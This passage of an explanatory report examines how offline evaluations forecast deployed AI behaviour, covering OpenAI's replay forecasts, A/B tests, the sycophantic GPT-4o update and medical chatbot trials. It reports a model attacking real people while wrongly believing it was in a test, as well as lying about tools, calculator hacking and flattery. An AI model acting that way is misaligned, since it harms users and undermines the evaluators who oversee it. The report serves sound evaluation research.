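Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat something real as part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the security evaluation it was taking. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour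 just because the model thought it was in a simulation.

### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact websites hundreds of times during one task. Developers can't easily restore all of those files and websites to their earlier state, and they can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it could cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

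Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response when the new model made the same request;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool requests and responses;
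- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 was then given a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also improving the judge, so a different judge might still be able to tell the two apart.

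Comparing the rates of misbehaviour is a more relevant test. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, most rates were similar to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the error bars. This was the easiest case, because the original session is less useful when a new model takes a different approach. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting, but they don't report any rates from after its release for comparison.

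OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious misalignment warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The accuracy of this forecast depends on how well the simulation matched real use.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses simulation for the more limited purpose of screening customer-service agents before release. The simulation supplies artificial responses for tools that could change real accounts. The screening caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank still bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers, so the simulation can be useful without predicting exact rates.

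### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't access OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with three newer models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly picked which of two models would have the lower rate of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

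The forecasts from WildChat were surprisingly good, given that its chats were two or three years old. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat prompts as in production, according to *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). But the forecasts were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to tools and agents, with errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat contains little work with tools or agents. About two-thirds of the chats in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

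Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hiding the reasoning had a larger effect on some categories. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which included two more models, it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

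Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97. This agreement between two offline tests doesn't show that either predicts production rates at the other companies, whose private conversations OpenAI can't see. The judge was an OpenAI model, which could have favoured other OpenAI models. Using a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

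### Failures too rare to appear

If a failure occurs in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once among N replayed replies is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a failure occurs once in ten million replies, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Developers would need to sample about 30 million replies for a 95% chance. But a product that sends a billion replies would produce about 100 such failures, which would be disastrous if each one helped somebody make a weapon.

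Finding no cases is therefore only weak reassurance. If a sample of 200,000 replies contains none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 200,000, or 1.5 per 100,000. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The study's claim about new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misalignment. They calculated that this should rule out any new type with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000, because at that rate they would expect 20 cases and fewer than ten would be very unlikely. But the calculation assumes that the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times, and the main evidence for its sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking.

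Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are more likely, then correcting for the biased sample. Suppose 1% of conversations concern medicines, and a dangerous error occurs in one in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. The overall rate is one in a million, so a random sample of 100,000 conversations would probably contain no errors. A sample of 100,000 conversations about medicines should contain about ten. Multiplying the error rate in that sample by 1% gives an estimate of the overall rate.

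This only works if the developers have some idea where the failures are. It would not help much with a danger from a new ability, because users of the old model had little reason to ask for something it couldn't do. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, alongside other tests aimed at specific dangers.

### Outside the replayed conversations

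The forecasts apply only to conversations like those in the sample, and new tools, world events and seasonal changes can alter what people ask. The ChatGPT data also left out business accounts, API use, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A company that builds a product on the API can't assume its customers will see the same rates.

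The list of categories has no entry for plain flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. A simulation could measure flattery if someone added it to the list, or the audit might detect it, but the 20 forecasts could all be accurate and still not reveal it.

Even a perfect forecast would cover only what the model writes, because the grader labels each reply without information about whether the user believed it, acted on it or was harmed. A false claim about a drug dose and one about a film might each count as one fabricated fact. In ISO/IEC 9126 terms, the study uses one external metric to predict another and does not measure quality in use.

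GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies both before and after release, so the comparison also depends on its accuracy as a grader. If it missed half of all lies about tools each time, the forecast could match the later measurement perfectly even though both were half the true rate. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but some of them rely on the model's written reasoning showing what it intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

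Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the study or published a detailed criticism of it. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mostly summarises the results. Outsiders can check the arithmetic and the registered forecasts, but they can't regrade the private conversations. Another company with its own chatbot could run the same test on its next release.

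## Live experiments: Booking.com's models and the GPT-4o update

A replayed conversation ends with the model's reply, so OpenAI's forecasts can't show how the user responds to it, whereas an A/B test records what real users do. Companies still test candidates offline first, because a live experiment takes time and exposes customers to a model that may be worse. Offline testing works only if the score predicts the result of the A/B test and that result reflects what customers gain.

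### Better models and more bookings

The travel website Booking.com uses machine learning to recommend destinations, summarise reviews and guess whether a customer is travelling with children. By 2018, it had validated hundreds of models in randomized trials (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, *Learning to Match*, 2018). *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) compares offline improvements with business results for 23 pairs of models. Each pair consists of a model that had proved its value in an earlier trial and a possible replacement. Not all of Booking.com's models were neural networks.

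The offline score was the AUC for classifiers and the mean reciprocal rank for models that rank items. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right item. If the right hotel comes first for one customer, second for another and fourth for a third, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.58. The researchers compared the percentage change in each offline score with the percentage change in a business measure, such as the share of visitors who make a booking.

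Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the two changes. With 23 pairs, the usual formula gives a 90% confidence interval from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a strong positive link is unlikely but a weak one is possible.

The comparison also mixes different products and measures. A 1% gain in ranking hotels may not be worth as much as a 1% gain in detecting family trips, so the link could be stronger within a single product. And every new model competed with one that already worked well. Bernardi and colleagues found that introducing machine learning tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects, so their models were useful even though offline gains didn't predict which replacements would be better. Their description of offline performance as "just a health check" seems fair.

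InfoQ (2026) reports that fewer than 25% of Booking.com's 150,000 experiments succeeded. Many of them tested changes that had nothing to do with models, but the results suggest a high baseline for predicting whether a change will succeed, since someone who always predicted failure would have been right more than 75% of the time.

### Why offline gains disappeared

Bernardi and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that a model may already have captured most of the available value. If customers can easily find a suitable hotel, a more accurate ranking gives them little reason to book more often.

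Improvement also makes further gains harder to detect. Booking.com compares two models using only the customers for whom they give different results. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model that is right for 80% of customers. Its replacement corrects half of the mistakes but makes new ones for 5% of customers, so the two models differ for 15%. Out of a million customers, 150,000 would enter the test. If a later refinement changed the result for 1%, only 10,000 would enter, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect among them would be almost four times as large.

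Another explanation is that the model was trained on the wrong target. Developers often train on clicks because clicks are plentiful and usually correlate with bookings. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked, presumably to compare the hotels, but the number of similar choices overwhelmed them and they booked less.

Customers may also dislike a prediction because it is accurate, which Bernardi and colleagues call the uncanny valley effect. Their example is a destination recommender whose accurate suggestions did not always please people.

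These explanations are plausible, but a correlation across 23 pairs can't show how much each one contributed. Speed may matter too. When Booking.com deliberately made its pages about 30% slower, the booking rate fell by about 0.5%. An accurate model could therefore lose money because it is slow, and offline accuracy doesn't measure speed.

### Closer agreement in search and shopping

Offline metrics predicted live results much better in Amazon's product search. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 offline metrics with live results for ranking models. The offline and live measures agreed on which of two models was better up to 97% of the time.

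This prediction is much easier than Booking.com's because all the models did the same job and the metric only had to show which was better, not by how much. The 97% is also the highest agreement in the study, so a company that chose a metric in advance might see lower agreement.

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) tested the size of the effect at OTTO, a German online shop. They trained one neural network with an adjustable setting that gives more weight to predicting either clicks or orders. They randomly divided shoppers into five groups, each with a different setting, and recorded about 26.5 million impressions over two weeks in 2024.

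Their first offline metric, Recall@20, is the share of clicked items that the model placed in its top 20. The second, order density, is the share of those correctly predicted items that shoppers then ordered. Suppose the test data contain 1,000 clicks, the model ranked 400 of the clicked items in its top 20, and shoppers ordered 20 of those 400. Recall is then 40% and order density is 5%. Their product, 2%, is the share of all clicks that the model predicted and that led to an order.

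| Offline metric | Live result | Change in live result per 1% rise in metric | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per impression | 0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | 1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | 0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

The settings that brought more clicks made each click slightly less likely to lead to an order, but still led to more units sold overall. A developer who looked only at orders per click would have chosen the wrong setting.

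The experiment covered millions of impressions but compared only five versions of one model, each with a different balance between clicks and orders. As the balance shifts towards clicks, every metric in the table tends to rise or fall steadily. Any of these metrics could therefore predict a live result that also rises or falls steadily, even if the metric measured the wrong thing. OTTO can use these results to choose a balance, but has less reason to rely on them for a new type of model.

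Results from a wider range of candidates are less consistent. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with A/B results for 20 versions of a coding assistant's model. One association between an offline and a live measure changed sign between two phases of development. The paper concludes that the results support hypotheses about particular outcomes "rather than a validated offline ranking of online performance".

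The rest of the product can also weaken the link. Advertising systems often use several pathways to find candidate advertisements, then rank the results. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) found that offline metrics generally correlated less with revenue at the finding stage than at an early ranking stage. If a model gets better at finding advertisements that another pathway already supplies, its offline score rises but revenue may not.

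### Correcting for what the old system showed

Records of past customers contain another bias, because people could respond only to items the old system showed them. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compared evaluations on sparse records, which cover few of the possible user-item pairs, with evaluations on dense records. How well the two agreed depended strongly on the dataset and the evaluation's design.

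Inverse propensity weighting corrects for what the old system chose to show. It gives more weight to responses to items that the new system would show more often than the old one did. If rᵢ is 1 when visit i led to a purchase and 0 otherwise, the estimated purchase rate under the new system is

(1/n) Σ rᵢ × (new system's chance of showing the item) / (old system's chance of showing it).

Suppose a shop shows each visitor either a lamp or a chair. The old system showed the lamp 90% of the time and the chair 10%, while the new one would show them 20% and 80% of the time. The records cover 1,000 visits:

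| Item | Times shown | Purchases | Weight per purchase | Weighted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 900 | 90 | 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 | 20 |
| Chair | 100 | 20 | 0.8/0.1 = 8 | 160 |

The old system sold something on 11% of visits. The estimate for the new system is (20 + 160)/1,000 = 18%, which is right if visitors still buy the lamp 10% of the times they see it and the chair 20% of the times they see it.

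The estimate depends heavily on the 20 chair purchases. If five more visitors had bought a chair, the estimate would have been 22% instead of 18%. If the old system had never shown the chair, the records would contain no information about how well it sells. Real shops have thousands of items, many of them rarely shown, so the weights can become very large. Developers can limit the weights, but that reintroduces some bias. Wilm and Normann say that this trade-off limits how far such methods scale.

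The weights can also improve live experiments. In *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025), they substantially reduce the error of an A/B test's estimate if the two versions behave similarly.

A much simpler correction worked for a booking platform where guests can reserve some homes without waiting for the host to accept. *A Smart Instant Book Filter Model based on Dual-Objective Optimization* (2026) used discounted cumulative gain, a ranking score that gives less credit to items further down a list. In its usual form, a booked home counts as 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. The developers compared offline changes in this score with live changes in bookings and found that they could multiply the offline changes by constant factors to get the live ones.

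That is good calibration after one adjustment, but the developers had to run the live experiment to learn the factors. The comparison also covered only seven settings, one learned by the model and six chosen by experts. Some of the experts' settings increased instant bookings more than the learned one but reduced total bookings, so the choice of setting depended on which measure mattered more to the company.

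### Misleading A/B tests

An A/B test can mismeasure even a new ranking's effect on bookings. Suppose a hotel has one room left, and someone who sees the new ranking books it before anyone in the other group can. The new ranking appears to be one booking ahead, but the hotel would have sold the room anyway. If the company gave everyone the new ranking, much of the apparent gain could disappear.

Timing is a more general problem. Customers who book a hotel won't know whether they chose well until they stay there, which may be months later. Booking.com also measures cancellations and customer-service requests, which should reveal some of the bad choices. A chatbot company has no equally obvious record of advice that turned out badly.

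### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

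An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the candid reply has the higher combined score, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good". In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

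OpenAI chose the favourable measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

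OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publicly explain even small updates.

This account comes from OpenAI, which didn't publish the test results or the weights of its reward signals. But the company has little reason to exaggerate how good the results looked, because that would make its tests look worse.

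The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it seemed, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A favourable result was therefore partly evidence that the training had worked, and much weaker evidence that the replies had become more useful.

### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

People usually rate a reply before they have acted on it. People often ask for advice because they don't know the answer, so they may also be unable to judge the reply.

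Suppose 100 people show a chatbot their business plans, of which 30 are sound. A candid model encourages those 30 and warns the other 70, while a flattering model encourages everyone. If people approve of 90% of encouraging replies but only 50% of warnings, the candid model gets 27 + 35 = 62 approvals and the flattering model gets 90. The flattering model wins the A/B test although it has given 70 people bad advice, and testing more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

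Approval ratings measure at least momentary satisfaction. Satisfaction is one part of quality in use in ISO/IEC 9126, but in this example the model that scores higher on satisfaction scores lower on effectiveness, and possibly on safety. OpenAI also looked at usage patterns in its A/B tests, but these are no easier to interpret. Someone may return to a chatbot because it helps, because it flatters them or because they depend on it.

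OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people discover that advice was bad and blame the chatbot, but it will help less if they never find out or remain grateful for the encouragement.

Later studies have tested sycophancy directly, including the AITA comparison by Wang, Baumann and colleagues and the simulated conversations about delusions by Kirgis and colleagues. Such tests could have shown OpenAI before release that the GPT-4o update was sycophantic, but they score the replies, not their effects on the people who receive them.

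Measuring that would take a longer experiment. A company could randomly give consenting users one of two versions for several weeks, then ask how their decisions had turned out. The company would need nearly 10,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52% in the share whose decisions turned out well. It would be harder to learn what they did with the advice and to decide which outcomes count as good.

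### Benchmarks that predict preferences

If developers know which models people prefer, they can adjust an offline test to predict those preferences. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) does this by weighting each benchmark question separately.

Suppose model X answers only the first of two questions correctly and model Y answers only the second. With equal weights they tie. If people prefer X, the method gives more weight to the first question. It does this by reducing a loss for every pair of models in which one is preferred:

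loss = ln(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))),

where s₁ is the preferred model's score and s₂ is the other's. With equal weights the loss is about 0.69. If the questions have weights of 2 and 0.5, X leads by 1.5 points and the loss falls to about 0.20.

Gutierrez and colleagues used results from the 4,364 of 4,576 models that had complete data. They used the smaller models to learn weights for 21,065 questions, then tried to predict which larger models would be preferred. The table gives rank correlations for models with more than 70 billion parameters. ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA are the reward models that supplied the preferences.

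| Target preference | Equal question weights | Best single task | Learned question weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Learning the weights helped considerably in three of the four rows, even compared with the single task that best matched the preference, but barely helped in the GPT2 row. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that a benchmark must already correlate positively with a preference for reweighting to help much.

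These preferences come from reward models, which are trained to imitate preferences, not from people using the language models. Each reward model scored the language models' replies to a separate set of prompts. Much of the data behind the honesty scores came from GPT-4's judgments rather than people's. The two helpfulness rows differ greatly, so the results depend heavily on the choice of reward model.

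Even real users' preferences would be a questionable target for some tasks. They are a reasonable guide to which tone people enjoy or which hotel photographs they find useful, because users can judge these things themselves. But for the business plans, users would prefer the flattering model. Reweighting the benchmark to match their preferences would then give more weight to questions that flattering models tend to answer correctly, making the benchmark more likely to select models that give bad advice.

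The method could use any reliable ranking of models in place of preferences, including one based on how well the models' users fared. But Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models to learn good weights. As few as 20 could be enough if they were well chosen, but they found no way to identify those models in advance. Following up the users of even 20 models would be a large undertaking.

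## Medical AI: accuracy alone and results with people using it

Researchers can check whether advice helped more easily in medicine than in business, because doctors can often agree in advance on what a person with certain symptoms should do. They can describe an invented patient, ask people using a chatbot to decide what that patient should do, and count how many get it right. This measures effectiveness, the part of quality in use that approval ratings can miss.

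### Ten invented patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

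Participants had to say what care the patient needed and which medical conditions had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers), or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions directly.

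Working alone, the models named at least one condition on the doctors' list 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

The gap between the models alone and participants using them was much smaller for choosing the level of care. The models chose correctly 56.3% of the time on their own, and participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The models were very good at naming illnesses but only moderately good at saying what to do about them, which matters more to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance. Even if every user had copied the models' answers exactly, the 94.9% score for naming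 illnesses would have been a poor guide to how often they chose the right level of care.

Participants may not have noticed that the chatbot hadn't helped. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. A company that judged the product by this measure would have drawn the wrong conclusion, as OpenAI did from its A/B tests of the GPT-4o update.

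### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the correct answers disappeared.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking with a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
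| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

GPT-4o scored 29 percentage points lower when talking with a participant than when reading the scenario itself, mostly because it didn't have all the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

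One missing detail could matter a great deal. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a good doctor would have asked about. That difference may explain the advice, which Bean and colleagues present as inconsistent because the messages were very similar.

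The models caused some of the errors. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In another two, a model focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

At least another 31 points were lost after GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. Two participants seem to have trusted the chatbot because they thought of it as a person, and one said it "seemed pretty confident".

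The scoring probably accounts for some of this second loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so participants who named fewer conditions had fewer chances to match. But naming more conditions doesn't obviously help a patient. Someone who hears that a headache could be a migraine or a brain haemorrhage still has to decide whether to go to hospital.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

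Bean and colleagues then checked whether two common offline tests would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with how well people using that model did on the matching scenario.

The exam scores were higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues describe the two sets of results as "largely uncorrelated", but don't give a figure for the correlation.

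The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. Only six exam questions covered tinnitus and ten covered bleeding around the brain, so one lucky guess could move a score by 10 to 17 percentage points. That noise would hide a modest correlation. The comparison is also mostly about which scenarios are hard. With only three models, it can't show whether exam scores would help someone choose the most useful chatbot.

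The other test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played each patient, with instructions to use everyday language and to rely on the assistant for medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. These figures are at least 26 and 13 points higher than the human participants' results. For naming conditions, though, the simulated figure was much closer to the human one than the models' 94.9% was.

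Bean and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the scenario averages for each model. A slope of 0.33 means that when the simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did about 3.3 points better. They conclude that the simulation was "only weakly predictive" of people's results for the level of care and had no relationship with their results for naming conditions.

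A slope is not a correlation, though, and the two can differ a lot. With ten scenarios, the correlation is

r = t/√(t² + 8),

where t is the slope divided by its standard error. GPT-4o's slope for the level of care is 0.33 ± 0.25. If the margin is a 95% confidence interval, the standard error is about 0.11, t is about 3.0 and r is about 0.7. The table gives the published slopes and the correlations that follow from them.

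| Model | Slope, level of care | Correlation | Slope, conditions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.7 | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.6 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.4 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | 0.4 | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.0 |

The simulations thus seem to have predicted moderately well in which scenarios people would choose the wrong level of care, at least with GPT-4o and Llama 3. The slopes are low partly because the simulated results were so extreme. In 26 of 30 cases, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did. With only ten scenarios, all of these correlations are very uncertain. There is no sign that the simulations predicted how well people would name conditions.

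### Letting the model ask the questions

The participants in this trial were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario. A person with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which an ordinary web search works fairly well, so a chatbot might help more with rare ones. The researchers used the models through APIs, and the companies' own chatbots might have given somewhat different replies.

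The trial's biggest limitation is now its age. It ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are far behind those available in late 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models, so its figures aren't a sound estimate of how people do with a chatbot today.

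Some later research addresses the causes of the gap. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first vague account and the organised case on which most tests are based. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, asking the patient about the symptoms and what led up to them. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

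Chatbots can also take a medical history. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. The researchers, most of them at Google, randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these four worked through standard medical questions, and the other two chose their own questions.

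The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. An answer counted as accurate if the correct diagnosis was among the five most likely on the list. The versions with standard questions were accurate 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the chatbot asks questions therefore seems to matter more than which questions it asks.

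SymptomAI was also more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations, but this comparison favours the chatbot because the doctors couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. The study measured accuracy against diagnoses that users said they had received from a health professional, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported one. However, accuracy was similar, at 72.6%, in a separate test with 1,509 people from a general US panel.

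These results suggest that better questions can recover much of what users leave out. They don't show whether people then choose the right answer from the list, because the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not the users' decisions. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in Bean's trial largely to incomplete or misleading information from users, but that explains less than half of the drop. For each of the three models, more correct answers disappeared after the model had mentioned them than before.

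Newer models don't always question patients well, either. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gave junior doctors and language models the same simulated patients for 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns of conversation. The doctors diagnosed 29 cases correctly on average, against about 16 for the models. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed heart failure when the simulated patient volunteered useful details. With a vaguer patient who had the same illness, it asked generic questions and missed the diagnosis. The use of simulated patients is a serious limitation, given Bean and colleagues' results.

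### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Many of them presumably wanted help with triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage means recommending care that is not urgent enough.

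Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. They wrote 60 case descriptions and entered each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. They instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. D meant going to the emergency department immediately, and C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

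The 51.6% figure represents 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered only two conditions. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, accounted for the other five. In another test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Combining the two sets would give an under-triage rate of 17%. Neither percentage measures what share of its users' emergencies the product misses, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

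The individual failures are still worrying. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health recognised an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but advised against going to hospital immediately because he could still speak in full sentences. It also showed a suicide helpline banner inconsistently. For one suicidal patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. The exam-style format is unlikely to explain this difference, because it was nearly the same in both cases.

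Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient because it used tidy case descriptions. Real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as in Bean's trial, so they should get worse results. OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it continually updates the model. The tests took place over three days in the product's first week, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, so they may be weak evidence about later versions.

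In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the measured error came from the format. They couldn't use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested other recent models through APIs. In their first experiment, published in March, five models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time with the exam-style instructions. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with messages written as a patient might write them.

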